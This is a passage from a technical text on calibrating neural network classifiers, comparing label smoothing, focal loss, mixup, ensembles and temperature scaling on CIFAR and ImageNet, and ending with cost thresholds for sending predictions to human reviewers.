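| Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 3.2% (2.2) | 4.3% (0.8) | 1.7% (0.9) |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.5% (2.4) | 1.9% (0.9) | 1.3% (0.9) |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 17.5% (2.1) | 7.8% (1.1) | 5.1% (1.1) |
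| ResNet-110 | 19.1% (2.3) | 11.0% (1.1) | 8.6% (1.2) |
| Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 15.3% (2.2) | 4.8% (1.0) | 2.1% (1.0) |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.0% (2.3) | 12.9% (1.2) | 4.2% (1.1) |

Every network trained with hard labels was overconfident. With label smoothing, the temperatures were 1 or lower on CIFAR-10 and 1 or higher on CIFAR-100, as the targets would lead one to expect. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports the same pattern, with temperatures of 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100.

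The Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 is the clearest case of overcorrection, because smoothing replaced its overconfidence with greater underconfidence. Its accuracy was 95.8% and its ECE was 4.3%, so its mean confidence was about 91.5% if nearly all its bins were underconfident. That is below the 95% target for the correct class, which is exactly 1 − ε because this study spread ε over the wrong classes only.

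A model can have a best temperature near 1 and still be poorly calibrated. The DenseNet trained with label smoothing on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 12.9% but a best temperature of only 1.2, and much of the error remained after temperature scaling. The model must have been overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

Focal loss also overcorrects if γ is too high. When Mukhoti and colleagues raised γ from 1 to 2 to 3 for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, its ECE fell from 2.7% to 1.4% and then rose to 1.7%, while its temperature fell from 1.3 to 0.9. The effect was much larger for a classifier of film reviews, whose ECE rose from 3.1% with γ = 2 to 16.1% with γ = 3. Its temperature at γ = 3 was 0.5, which indicates severe underconfidence.

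A network trained with a well-chosen focal loss can still make accurate predictions with high confidence. A 110-layer ResNet trained on hard labels with cross-entropy had a confidence above 99% on 97% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and 96.3% of those predictions were right. With focal loss, it had a confidence above 99% on 61% of the images, and 99.5% of those predictions were right.

Thulasidasan and colleagues compared the other methods in 2019 on an 18-layer ResNet:

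| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 95.1% | 2.3%, over | 78.3% | 4.9%, over |
| Mild mixup (α = 0.4 or 0.5) | 96.2% | 1.9%, unclear | 79.6% | 3.5%, unclear |
| Strong mixup (α = 1) | 96.0% | 10.0%, under | 79.5% | 9.1%, under |
| Label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | 95.5% | 8.9%, under | 79.1% | 6.6%, unclear |
| Entropy penalty (β = 0.1 or 1) | 95.6% | 4.6%, unclear | 78.5% | 60%, under |

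The researchers say whether the network was overconfident or underconfident only for strong mixup, but the direction can be inferred from the error rate in some of the other cases. Overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the error rate. The smoothed CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 4.5% and an ECE of 8.9%, so at least 4.4 points of its ECE, about half, came from underconfidence. Because the training target was about 90%, underconfidence probably accounted for nearly all of the ECE.

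The ECE of 60% for the entropy penalty may well be right, though it looks like a misprint for 6%. With β = 1 and a hundred classes, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 28%. A network with 78.5% accuracy would have this ECE if its mean confidence on test images was about 18%.

Mild mixup had the lowest ECE on both sets, but the networks had little overconfidence to remove. With hard labels, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was 4.9%, compared with 15% to 21% in the 2020 experiments. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and reported results from the epoch that did best on validation images, while Mukhoti and colleagues trained for 350 epochs. The same amount of smoothing can leave a network overconfident after long training but make it underconfident after shorter training.

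### Wrong labels as accidental smoothing

Wrong training labels also soften the target, except that nobody has chosen the strength. Suppose someone replaces 30% of the labels in CIFAR-100 with labels drawn at random from the hundred classes. A few replacements will happen to be correct, so the share of correct labels is

$$1 - 0.3 + \frac{0.3}{100} = 0.703$$

Label smoothing with ε = 0.3 would give this target. A network that learns what pictures of each class have in common, without memorising individual labels, should therefore be about 70% confident.

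Zhao and colleagues stated this as a lemma in 2020. Their world contains only two inputs, **v**, which belongs to class 1, and its mirror image **−v**, which belongs to class 0. In the training data, a share $p_+$ of the labels for **v** and a share $p_-$ of those for **−v** are wrong. In the test data, the share is $p_{\text{test}}$ for both, and all three shares are below one half. With unlimited training data, the linear classifier with the lowest cross-entropy has

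$$\text{confidence}(v) = 1-p_+, \quad \text{confidence}(-v) = 1-p_-, \quad \text{accuracy} = 1-p_{\text{test}}$$

The signed gap for **v** is therefore $p_{\text{test}} - p_+$. If 30% of its training labels are wrong and the test labels are clean, the classifier is always right but only 70% confident.

The lemma holds because cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies. The network can't memorise individual labels in this setting, because all copies of **v** are identical and must get the same probability. But real photographs differ from one another, so a large network can memorise a wrong label for a particular picture.

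In the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier, Zhao and colleagues put 30% label noise on half of the classes. The signed gap was −6.2 points on the noisy classes and +1.3 points on the clean ones. The direction agrees with the lemma, but the underconfidence is much smaller than 30 points because the network also made genuine mistakes. A similar experiment on CIFAR-10, with a 20-layer ResNet, gave an overall ECE of 6.5%.

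The researchers attribute the underconfidence to ending training before the network had fitted all its labels. When they added label noise to every CIFAR-100 class, validation accuracy peaked at epoch 61, compared with epoch 172 for clean labels. If training had continued until the network had memorised the wrong labels too, its confidence could have grown without limit again.

Random label errors soften the training targets, and label smoothing softens them further. If 10% of the labels in a ten-class set are random and the user also applies label smoothing with ε = 0.1, a standard setting, the effective target for the correct class is 0.81 + 0.19/10, or 82.9%. A network with 95% accuracy on correctly labelled test images would then be underconfident by about 12 points.

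### Mixup combined with ensembles

Averaging the probabilities of an ensemble's members also lowers confidence, because the members often disagree. Suppose one network gives 90% to cat and 10% to dog, and another gives 30% to cat and 70% to dog. Their confidences, 90% and 70%, average 80%, but the averaged probabilities are 60% for cat and 40% for dog, so the ensemble's confidence is only 60%. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members. Its accuracy is usually higher than theirs, which lowers the signed gap further.

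This helps if the members are overconfident and does harm if they are already underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, made the argument exact for two classes. They measured overconfidence with the score

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr]$$

where *p* is the predicted probability of class 1 and *y* is 1 or 0. The score is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average of two classifiers,

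$$D\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right) = \frac{D(p_1)+D(p_2)}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_1-p_2)^2\bigr]$$

The last term grows as the two disagree more. Even if both are perfectly calibrated, their average is underconfident unless they always give the same probabilities.

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues showed how large the effect can be in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020). They trained ensembles of four 28-layer Wide-ResNets, either as separate networks or as a BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights. The table includes CAMixup, their proposed correction.

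| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 96.7% | 0.8% | 82.7% | 2.1% |
| Separate networks, mixup | 97.1% | 6.2% | 83.9% | 9.4% |
| Separate networks, CAMixup | 97.0% | 1.9% | 83.7% | 5.2% |
| BatchEnsemble | 96.2% | 1.8% | 81.9% | 2.8% |
| BatchEnsemble, mixup | 97.0% | 6.4% | 83.1% | 9.7% |
| BatchEnsemble, CAMixup | 96.9% | 1.2% | 83.0% | 2.3% |

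Mixup improved accuracy in every case but at least tripled the ECE. Reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100 showed that only the models trained with mixup were underconfident and that, among these, the ensemble was more underconfident than the single network.

Softened labels, rather than data augmentation in general, seem to cause the underconfidence. Label smoothing also worsened the calibration of ensembles on CIFAR-10, especially with ε of 0.2 or more. AugMix, which distorts the training images but leaves their labels unchanged, did not make ensembles underconfident.

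The experiment is a rather harsh test, because Wen and colleagues used α = 1, a strength that had already made single networks underconfident in 2019 experiments. Milder mixup would probably have done less harm. On ImageNet, adding mixup to a BatchEnsemble raised the ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

CAMixup turns mixup on or off separately for each class. After every epoch, it compares accuracy with mean confidence on the validation images of each class. If the network is underconfident on a class, the next epoch uses ordinary images for that class; otherwise it uses mixup. On CIFAR-10, the method applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of the epochs, and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. It made the BatchEnsemble better calibrated than it had been without mixup, and kept most of mixup's gain in accuracy. An ensemble of separate networks, however, remained worse calibrated with CAMixup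 than without any mixup.

Ensembles are more attractive when data is scarce, because single networks trained on few images tend to be very overconfident and disagree a lot with each other. Rahaman and Thiery trained sets of 30 ResNets on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images or 5,000 CIFAR-100 images. Averaging the networks' predictions consistently lowered confidence, which improved calibration only where the individual networks were overconfident. Networks trained with mixup were typically underconfident already.

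The amount of mixup that suits a small training set also depends on the image. Rahaman and Thiery measured how far each CIFAR-10 test image was from the nearest of the 1,000 training images, using a separate network trained without labels to compare images. Overconfidence increased with distance, particularly when mixup was weak. A mixup strength that gives a small average gap between confidence and accuracy can therefore still leave the classifier overconfident on unusual images.

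The problem persists with a full training set. When trained with mixup on all the CIFAR-100 training images, single networks with dropout had an average ECE of 4.9%, but averaging twenty predictions raised it to 9.1%. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the predictions first and then fitting a single temperature to the result.

### Adjusting the strength during training

Published label-smoothing settings vary too much to copy safely. Two 2020 studies applied label smoothing to a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing* (2020) reports that smoothing cut the ECE from 13.1% to 2.3%, but in the focal-loss study the network still had an ECE of 11.0% with smoothing. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) searched for the best smoothing strength, ε, in steps of 0.01 and found 0.07 for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 but only 0.02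 for a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

In *Adaptive confidence calibration*, a master's thesis at McGill University, Pearce (2021) examined what happens when researchers use default settings without checking them. The thesis trained two types of network with label smoothing at 0.05, mixup at 0.2, or dropout at 0.2 in the last layer only, and split the ECE into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. With label smoothing on CIFAR-100, more than 99% of the ECE was underconfidence. With dropout, all of the ECE was overconfidence on both image sets. A new method may therefore look better than such a baseline because the baseline's setting was badly chosen.

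This conflicts with the focal-loss study, in which smoothing at 0.05 left most CIFAR-100 networks slightly overconfident. Pearce trained for 150 epochs instead of 350, so the networks had less time to become confident, but neither study tested whether this explains the difference.

Pearce's remedy adjusts the strength θ after every epoch, using the two parts of the ECE on 5,000 validation images:

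$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta + 0.5\,\bigl(\text{ECE}_{\text{over}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{under}}\bigr)$$

The rule strengthens the regularisation if the network is mainly overconfident and weakens it if the network is mainly underconfident. For example, 4 points of overconfidence and 1 point of underconfidence would raise ε by 0.015. The strength stays fixed for the first 30 epochs, while the network is still learning the basics. The table gives the ECE on test images.

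| Method | VGG11, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | VGG11, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 6.9% | 4.0% | 19.1% | 15.2% |
| Label smoothing, fixed | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Label smoothing, adaptive | 4.7% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixup, fixed | 7.3% | 5.2% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Mixup, adaptive | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Dropout, fixed | 6.7% | 4.5% | 19.4% | 15.0% |
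| Dropout, adaptive | 2.4% | 2.9% | 6.2% | 7.0% |

The adaptive version had a lower ECE in eleven of the twelve comparisons, usually with slightly lower accuracy. The exception was label smoothing for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, where the default was already close to the rule's final value. The final smoothing strengths ranged from 0.027 to 0.053. The mixup strength ended at about 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100, and the dropout rate rose above 0.96. Pearce notes that using a dropout rate that high from the start would make learning too slow.

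Pearce also tried a separate smoothing strength for each class. On CIFAR-10, this cut the ECE further, from 4.7% to 2.7% for VGG11 and from 2.8% to 1.7% for the ResNet. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet improved only slightly and VGG11 got worse, probably because each class has only about 50 validation images for estimating its error.

The strength can also be set for each training image from the network's current prediction, which requires no validation images. Mukhoti and colleagues tried this with focal loss, using γ = 5 when the correct class had a probability below 20% and γ = 3 otherwise. Compared with a fixed γ of 3, this gave mixed results on CIFAR-100, lowering the ECE of the 50-layer ResNet from 5.1% to 4.5% but raising that of the Wide-ResNet from 2.1% to 3.0%.

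Pearce's rule stops adjusting when overconfidence and underconfidence are equal, even if both are large. With adaptive dropout, the two were almost equal for VGG11 on CIFAR-100, but its ECE was still 6.2%. The model was underconfident in its low-confidence predictions and overconfident in its high-confidence ones, and changing a single regularisation strength could not correct both.

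## Correcting confidence after training

Researchers can also correct an overconfident network's scores after training, without changing its weights. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, *T*. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still describes it as a strong baseline that needs almost no extra computation.

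### Dividing the logits by a temperature

With temperature *T*, the probability of class *k* becomes

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 4, 2 and 1.

| *T* | Logits after division | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 |

As *T* grows, the confidence falls towards one third, and as *T* approaches zero, it rises towards 1. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

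To find *T*, researchers minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the held-out images. A higher *T* reduces the loss on confident mistakes but increases it on confident correct predictions. Guo and colleagues derived the point where the two effects balance:

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}(T)\,z_{ik}$$

The left side adds up the logits of the correct classes, and the right side adds up the expected logits under the corrected probabilities. The earlier two-class network, with logits of 8 and 4, is 98% confident but right 90% of the time. Its correct class therefore has an average logit of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4, or 7.6. The right side gives the same average when the confidence is 90%, which requires a *T* of 1.82.

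A computer can find *T* in a fraction of a second. *Rethinking Early Stopping*, a 2025 paper by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, recommends searching over 1/*T* instead of *T*, because the loss is then convex. If a network labels every held-out image correctly, the best *T* would be zero and every confidence would become 100%. To guard against this, the paper's method mixes in the uniform distribution with a weight of 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* held-out images.

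A fitted *T* above 1 suggests overconfidence, and one below 1 suggests underconfidence. When Guo and colleagues refitted *T* throughout a training run on CIFAR-100, it kept rising as the network grew more confident. CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, is underconfident when it labels CIFAR images without further training. According to *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025), CLIP's calibration improves when *T* is near 0.5.

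### Temperature scaling and its rivals

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared several corrections on their 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100, fitting each one on 5,000 held-out images.

| Correction | ECE | Test error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.50 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.04 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.05 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.44 |
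| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.21 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.56 |

Histogram binning and isotonic regression correct each class separately, as a yes-or-no question such as "willow or not?", and then rescale the hundred results to sum to one. This can change which class scores highest, which is how histogram binning raised the error by seven points. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) add in *h-calibration* that the rescaling can also spoil the calibration gained from the separate corrections.

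Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by one number and adds a second, so it fits 200 numbers for a hundred classes. The fitted multipliers were nearly equal, which made the method almost the same as temperature scaling. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. This requires 10,100 numbers, far too many to fit on 5,000 images, and it left the network worse calibrated than before.

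Guo and colleagues wrote that temperature scaling beat every other method on image tasks, but their results include exceptions. On a set of car photographs, histogram binning had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.74%, compared with 2.35% for temperature scaling. However, histogram binning also raised the classification error there by about two percentage points.

A single temperature is not always enough. Zhao, Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, corrected a 50-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100 with 5,000 held-out images, and temperature scaling only reduced its ECE from 11.88% to 4.67%. Their method, InvLT, passes every logit through the same curve *f* before the softmax:

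$$(z_1, \dots, z_K) \;\rightarrow\; (f(z_1), \dots, f(z_K))$$

Temperature scaling is the special case where *f* is a straight line, $f(z) = z/T$. InvLT uses a small neural network for *f*, which can compress high logits more than low ones. As long as *f* always rises, the predicted class stays the same. To encourage a rising *f*, InvLT trains a second small network to undo it, since a continuous curve that can be undone must either always rise or always fall. This doesn't guarantee a rising curve, but accuracy didn't change in any of the experiments.

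InvLT cut the ECE to 1.67% and the NLL to 0.79, compared with an NLL of 0.91 for temperature scaling. The lower NLL may be partly because a nonlinear curve can use the overall level of the logits, which the softmax ignores. An older, slower method that also learns a rising curve reached the same NLL, with an ECE of 2.48%, so most of the benefit seems to come from transforming the logits nonlinearly rather than from InvLT's particular method.

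### The case against regularising for calibration

If calibration can be corrected so easily after training, regularising a network to improve it may be unnecessary or even harmful. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a 32-layer ResNet with ordinary cross-entropy and with three alternatives: label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the absolute size of the logits. For each alternative they chose the strength that gave the lowest ECE on the test images, which favours the alternatives in the comparison before correction.

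| Training loss | Accuracy | ECE before correction | Fitted *T* | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 90.5% | 6.4% | 2.51 | 0.95% | 0.74% |
| Label smoothing | 90.1% | 2.7% | 0.96 | 2.54% | 0.94% |
| Logit penalty | 90.1% | 2.9% | 0.95 | 2.71% | 1.16% |
| Focal loss | 87.8% | 3.0% | 0.76 | 1.39% | 1.65% |
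| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 64.6% | 19.5% | 2.19 | 1.35% | 1.27% |
| Label smoothing | 63.7% | 2.3% | 1.04 | 1.37% | 2.01% |
| Logit penalty | 63.1% | 8.1% | 1.24 | 3.92% | 1.56% |
| Focal loss | 60.4% | 2.3% | 0.97 | 2.14% | 1.83% |

Before temperature scaling, cross-entropy had by far the highest ECE on both image sets. Afterwards it had the lowest, although label smoothing nearly matched it on CIFAR-100. The only exception in the study was a set of newsgroup posts, on which the network with the logit penalty had an ECE of 2.7% after scaling, against 3.1% for cross-entropy.

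Wang and colleagues tried five strengths of label smoothing and found the best temperature for each after every epoch. Stronger smoothing left a higher calibration error after this correction. Choosing the strength by uncorrected ECE therefore doesn't explain why label smoothing did worse after correction, though it could have put the other regularised networks at a disadvantage.

They attribute the result to regularisation reducing the differences between easy and hard images. For each training image, they recorded the epoch from which the network always labelled it correctly. Images learned late are presumably harder. With cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range, so images learned early could be distinguished from those learned late. Label smoothing and the logit penalty compressed the logits into a narrow range where the two groups overlapped.

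A made-up example with two classes shows why a single temperature can't fix this. Two networks are both 99% accurate on easy images and 70% accurate on hard ones. The arrows show confidence before and after temperature scaling.

| | Share of images | Accuracy | Confidence, ordinary network | Confidence, regularised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy images | 80% | 99% | 100% → 99% | 97% → 98% |
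| Hard images | 20% | 70% | 93% → 70% | 78% → 81% |
| ECE | | | 5.3% → 0% | 3.2% → 2.9% |

The ordinary network's logits are all three times too large, so a temperature of 3 corrects them exactly. The regularised network is slightly underconfident on easy images and overconfident on hard ones. Its mean confidence already equals its accuracy, and the fitted temperature of 0.89 barely improves its calibration. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in their reliability diagrams for CIFAR-10, where the regularised networks remained overconfident on their least certain predictions.

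Much of the information about difficulty must have survived label smoothing, however, in a form that a single temperature can't use. Histogram binning can move the two groups in opposite directions, so it would correct both networks in the example perfectly. In the real experiment on CIFAR-10, it reduced the calibration error with label smoothing to 0.94%, close to the 0.74% for cross-entropy.

Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite of regularisation, an inverse focal loss that multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1+p)^\gamma$, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. This gives extra weight to images the network already classifies confidently. It usually made overconfidence worse, but after temperature scaling the ECE on both CIFAR sets was lower than with cross-entropy. With histogram binning there was no clear trend.

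*A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) compares cross-entropy with evidential training, in which the network outputs an estimate of the evidence for each class. On one set of scans, evidential training had the lower ECE before correction, at 5.1% to 6.0% against 7.7% to 8.5% for cross-entropy. After temperature scaling, cross-entropy had the lower ECE, at 2.5% to 3.1% against 3.9% to 4.4%. On a second set of scans, evidential training had no advantage before correction. Researchers comparing the calibration of training methods should therefore first fit a separate temperature for each.

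### When regularisation is still worthwhile

Regularisation is still useful when there are no held-out images for fitting a temperature, but its strength can't be tuned without them. Wang and colleagues found that a small change in strength could raise the ECE considerably, and that the best strength fell steadily as they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 3,000 to 40,000 images, much as the best penalty does in logistic regression. Mild regularisation will still probably help a network trained on few images, because such a network tends to be very overconfident.

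Improving accuracy is a better reason to regularise, because temperature scaling can't do it. The regularised networks in the 2021 study were slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, but in other experiments on CIFAR, mixup and weight decay substantially reduced the number of mistakes.

Some regularisers also improve the probabilities in ways that temperature scaling can't. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, use the network's internal representations to find each training image's ten nearest neighbours, then penalise the network for giving neighbours very different probabilities. If a network is 95% confident about one picture and 65% confident about a near-identical one, at least one of the scores is probably wrong, and moving the scores closer together should reduce the error on average.

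Horowitz and Gal proved that averaging the confidences of two neighbours with the same predicted class reduces their expected squared calibration error exactly when

$$(a_i - a_j)^2 < \mathbb{E}\bigl[(e_i - e_j)^2\bigr]$$

where *a* is the true probability that a prediction is correct, *e* is confidence minus that probability, and the average is over repeated training runs. Only the difference between the two errors matters. If both neighbours are overconfident by ten points, averaging changes nothing, but a temperature can remove this shared error. The two methods therefore complement each other.

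Their experiments support this. They compared the method with ordinary cross-entropy and six other training methods, including label smoothing and focal loss, on eight image and tabular tasks. After temperature scaling, the method had the lowest NLL on seven tasks. Its ECE before scaling was less impressive, so ranking by ECE at that stage would have undervalued it. The result shows that "train with plain cross-entropy and correct afterwards" is too simple as a general rule, though it doesn't contradict the 2021 study, which tested regularisers that act on every prediction's confidence.

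### Separating calibration from refinement

The ECE does not register lost differences between easy and hard images. It would be zero if the regularised network in the two-class example gave every image a confidence of 93.2%, its overall accuracy. The split into calibration error and refinement error in *Rethinking Early Stopping* does register them. For a network *f*,

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g\, \text{loss}(g \circ f), \qquad \text{calibration error} = \text{loss}(f) - \min_g\, \text{loss}(g \circ f)$$

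Here *g* is any rule that replaces the network's probabilities with others, and $g \circ f$ is the network followed by that rule. Refinement error is the loss that the best possible correction leaves behind. Calibration error is the part that it removes. With NLL as the loss, the example comes out like this:

| Network | NLL | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.278 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
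| Regularised | 0.178 | 0.011 | 0.167 |
| 93.2% confidence for every image | 0.248 | 0 | 0.248 |

Someone who picked the network with the lowest calibration error would choose the last one, which is the worst of the three after correction.

Nobody can search over every possible *g* with a few thousand images, so Berta and colleagues use only temperature scaling. After every epoch, they fit a temperature and use the remaining validation loss to estimate the refinement error. They keep the network from the epoch with the lowest estimate, even if it is badly overconfident, and correct its confidence with the fitted temperature. The same rule works for choosing a weight decay strength λ or any other setting.

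The rule was tested on two types of network, each trained ten times with 10% of the training images set aside for validation. Both stopping rules in the table are followed by temperature scaling.

| Network | NLL, stopped at lowest validation loss | NLL, stopped at lowest refinement error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
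| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |

The improvement is only 2% to 4%, but it takes almost no extra work. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's accuracy also rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, because the ordinary rule had stopped training too soon. Stopping at the best validation accuracy worked about as well on CIFAR-10 but less well on CIFAR-100, where the ResNet's NLL was 1.001.

In a simulation of logistic regression with 2,000 examples and 1,000 features, choosing λ by refinement and then correcting the confidence would lower the loss by about 2%, compared with choosing λ by the total loss. In other versions of the problem, the gain reached 25%. In the CIFAR-100 results described earlier, the stronger weight decay also gave a lower loss after temperature scaling.

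### How many held-out images a temperature needs

One number takes little data to fit. For the two-class network with a *T* of 1.82, a standard calculation gives the random error from using a limited number of held-out images:

| Held-out images | Standard error of *T* | Standard error of corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.4 points |

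Even 100 images would therefore be enough to correct most of an eight-point overconfidence. Real networks have more varied logits, but experiments on them show a similar result. Wang and colleagues varied the number of held-out images from 1,000 to 5,000 and found that temperature scaling gave a low ECE with only 1,000, while histogram binning needed more.

Methods that fit separate numbers for each class can fail badly when images are scarce. Zhao, Zhan and Shen tried to correct the confidence of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, using only 500 held-out images. Vector scaling raised the ECE from 12.8% to 43.4%, and isotonic regression raised it to 33.5%.

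Choosing a stopping point by refinement takes more data than fitting one temperature, because it requires comparing many epochs whose losses differ only slightly. In tests on 196 tabular data sets, Berta and colleagues found that the advantage of choosing by refinement became clear at about 1,600 validation examples and could not be distinguished from noise below that. For smaller validation sets, they suggest cross-validation, which uses every example for both training and checking.

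The held-out images should also resemble those the network will classify in use, since even a corrected network can give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar images.

### A separate temperature for each class

A single temperature fits the average image, so it can worsen calibration for classes with few training images, as Zhao and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 in 2020. Their remedy, class-wise temperature scaling, groups the held-out images by predicted class and fits a temperature to each group. A new image's logits are all divided by the temperature for its predicted class, so the prediction doesn't change.

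In the experiment with scarce classes, class-wise scaling improved on the uncorrected network for all ten classes plotted. The paper gives exact figures for the experiment with 30% label noise in half the classes. There, no single temperature could suit both the noisy classes, for which the network's predictions were underconfident, and the clean ones, for which they were overconfident.

| Correction | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 worst class | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 worst class |
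|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 21.1% | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| One temperature | 3.7% | 13.9% | 3.6% | 32.7% |
| One temperature per class | 1.2% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 23.7% |
| Vector scaling | 1.3% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 18.3% |

The improvement was large on CIFAR-10, where each class had 500 held-out images, and much smaller on CIFAR-100, where each had 50. Vector scaling did even better on the worst classes, and on CIFAR-100 it raised overall accuracy by 1.3 points. That gain came from fewer mistakes on the clean classes, but vector scaling made more mistakes on the noisy classes, which were already the least accurate.

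With 50 images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a class's accuracy is nearly 6 percentage points, so the temperatures for many of the hundred classes must have been quite inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues proved upper bounds on this kind of error. When all classes share one temperature, the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for *n* held-out images, regardless of the number of classes. If each of *K* equally common classes has its own temperature, the bound shrinks like $\sqrt{K/n}$, which is ten times as large for a hundred classes.

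In the experiment with scarce classes, the small classes kept all 50 of their held-out images, which is more than rare classes usually have in practice. For classes with fewer held-out images, Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping each class's temperature close to a shared one, or grouping classes of similar size and label quality and fitting one temperature per group. They didn't test either idea, but a few hundred held-out images might be enough to fit two temperatures, one for the common classes and one for the rare ones.

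## When a confidence score can be trusted

Temperature scaling can bring a network's confidence into line with its accuracy, at least on images like those used to fit the temperature. Whether the corrected scores are good enough depends on what people do with them. Suppose a wrong label costs a company 10 and paying someone to review an image costs 1. If a label has a probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs 10 × (1 − *p*) on average. Accepting is therefore cheaper than reviewing when

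$$10\,(1-p) < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.9$$

An image should go to a reviewer when the classifier's confidence is below 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. If a review costs 1 and a mistake costs 10, this threshold is 0.9. The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. A reviewer who gets 3% of the images wrong raises the cost of a review to 1.3, which lowers the threshold to 0.87.

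### The price of a ten-point error

The company doesn't know *p*, so it uses the network's confidence instead. The table shows what happens if the confidence is wrong.

| Network | Confidence | Accuracy | Decision | Cost per image | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 95% | 95% | Accept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overconfident by 10 points | 95% | 85% | Accept | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Underconfident by 10 points | 85% | 95% | Review | 1.0 | 0.5 |
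| Overconfident by 30 points | 95% | 65% | Accept | 3.5 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 images like those in the second row, the company expects 50 mistakes and gets 150. The mistakes cost it 1,500, whereas reviewing every image would have cost 1,000. If all the network's scores are ten points too high, the labels are at most 90% accurate for any group of images with the same score, and the company shouldn't accept any labels based on the score alone.

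Underconfidence leads to needless reviews. If scores are ten points too low, every image scored between 80% and 90% goes to a reviewer even though its label is more than 90% likely to be right. For 1,000 images like those in the third row, reviewing them costs 1,000, while accepting the labels would cost 500.

In this example, a ten-point error wastes the same amount in either direction, but larger errors don't. A needless review wastes at most 1, the loss assigned to a review, while wrongly accepting a label can waste up to 9. With these values, severe overconfidence is therefore much more wasteful than severe underconfidence, unless reviewers are so scarce that needless reviews delay necessary ones.

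### Averages over a group

Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that the rule makes the right choice for a particular image. Suppose a network gives 92% confidence to each image in a batch. Three quarters of the images are sharp, and it labels 99% of them correctly. The rest are blurred, and it labels 71% of them correctly. The overall accuracy is 92%, so the scores are calibrated, and the company accepts every label. But accepting the label of a blurred image costs 2.9 on average, almost three times the price of a review.

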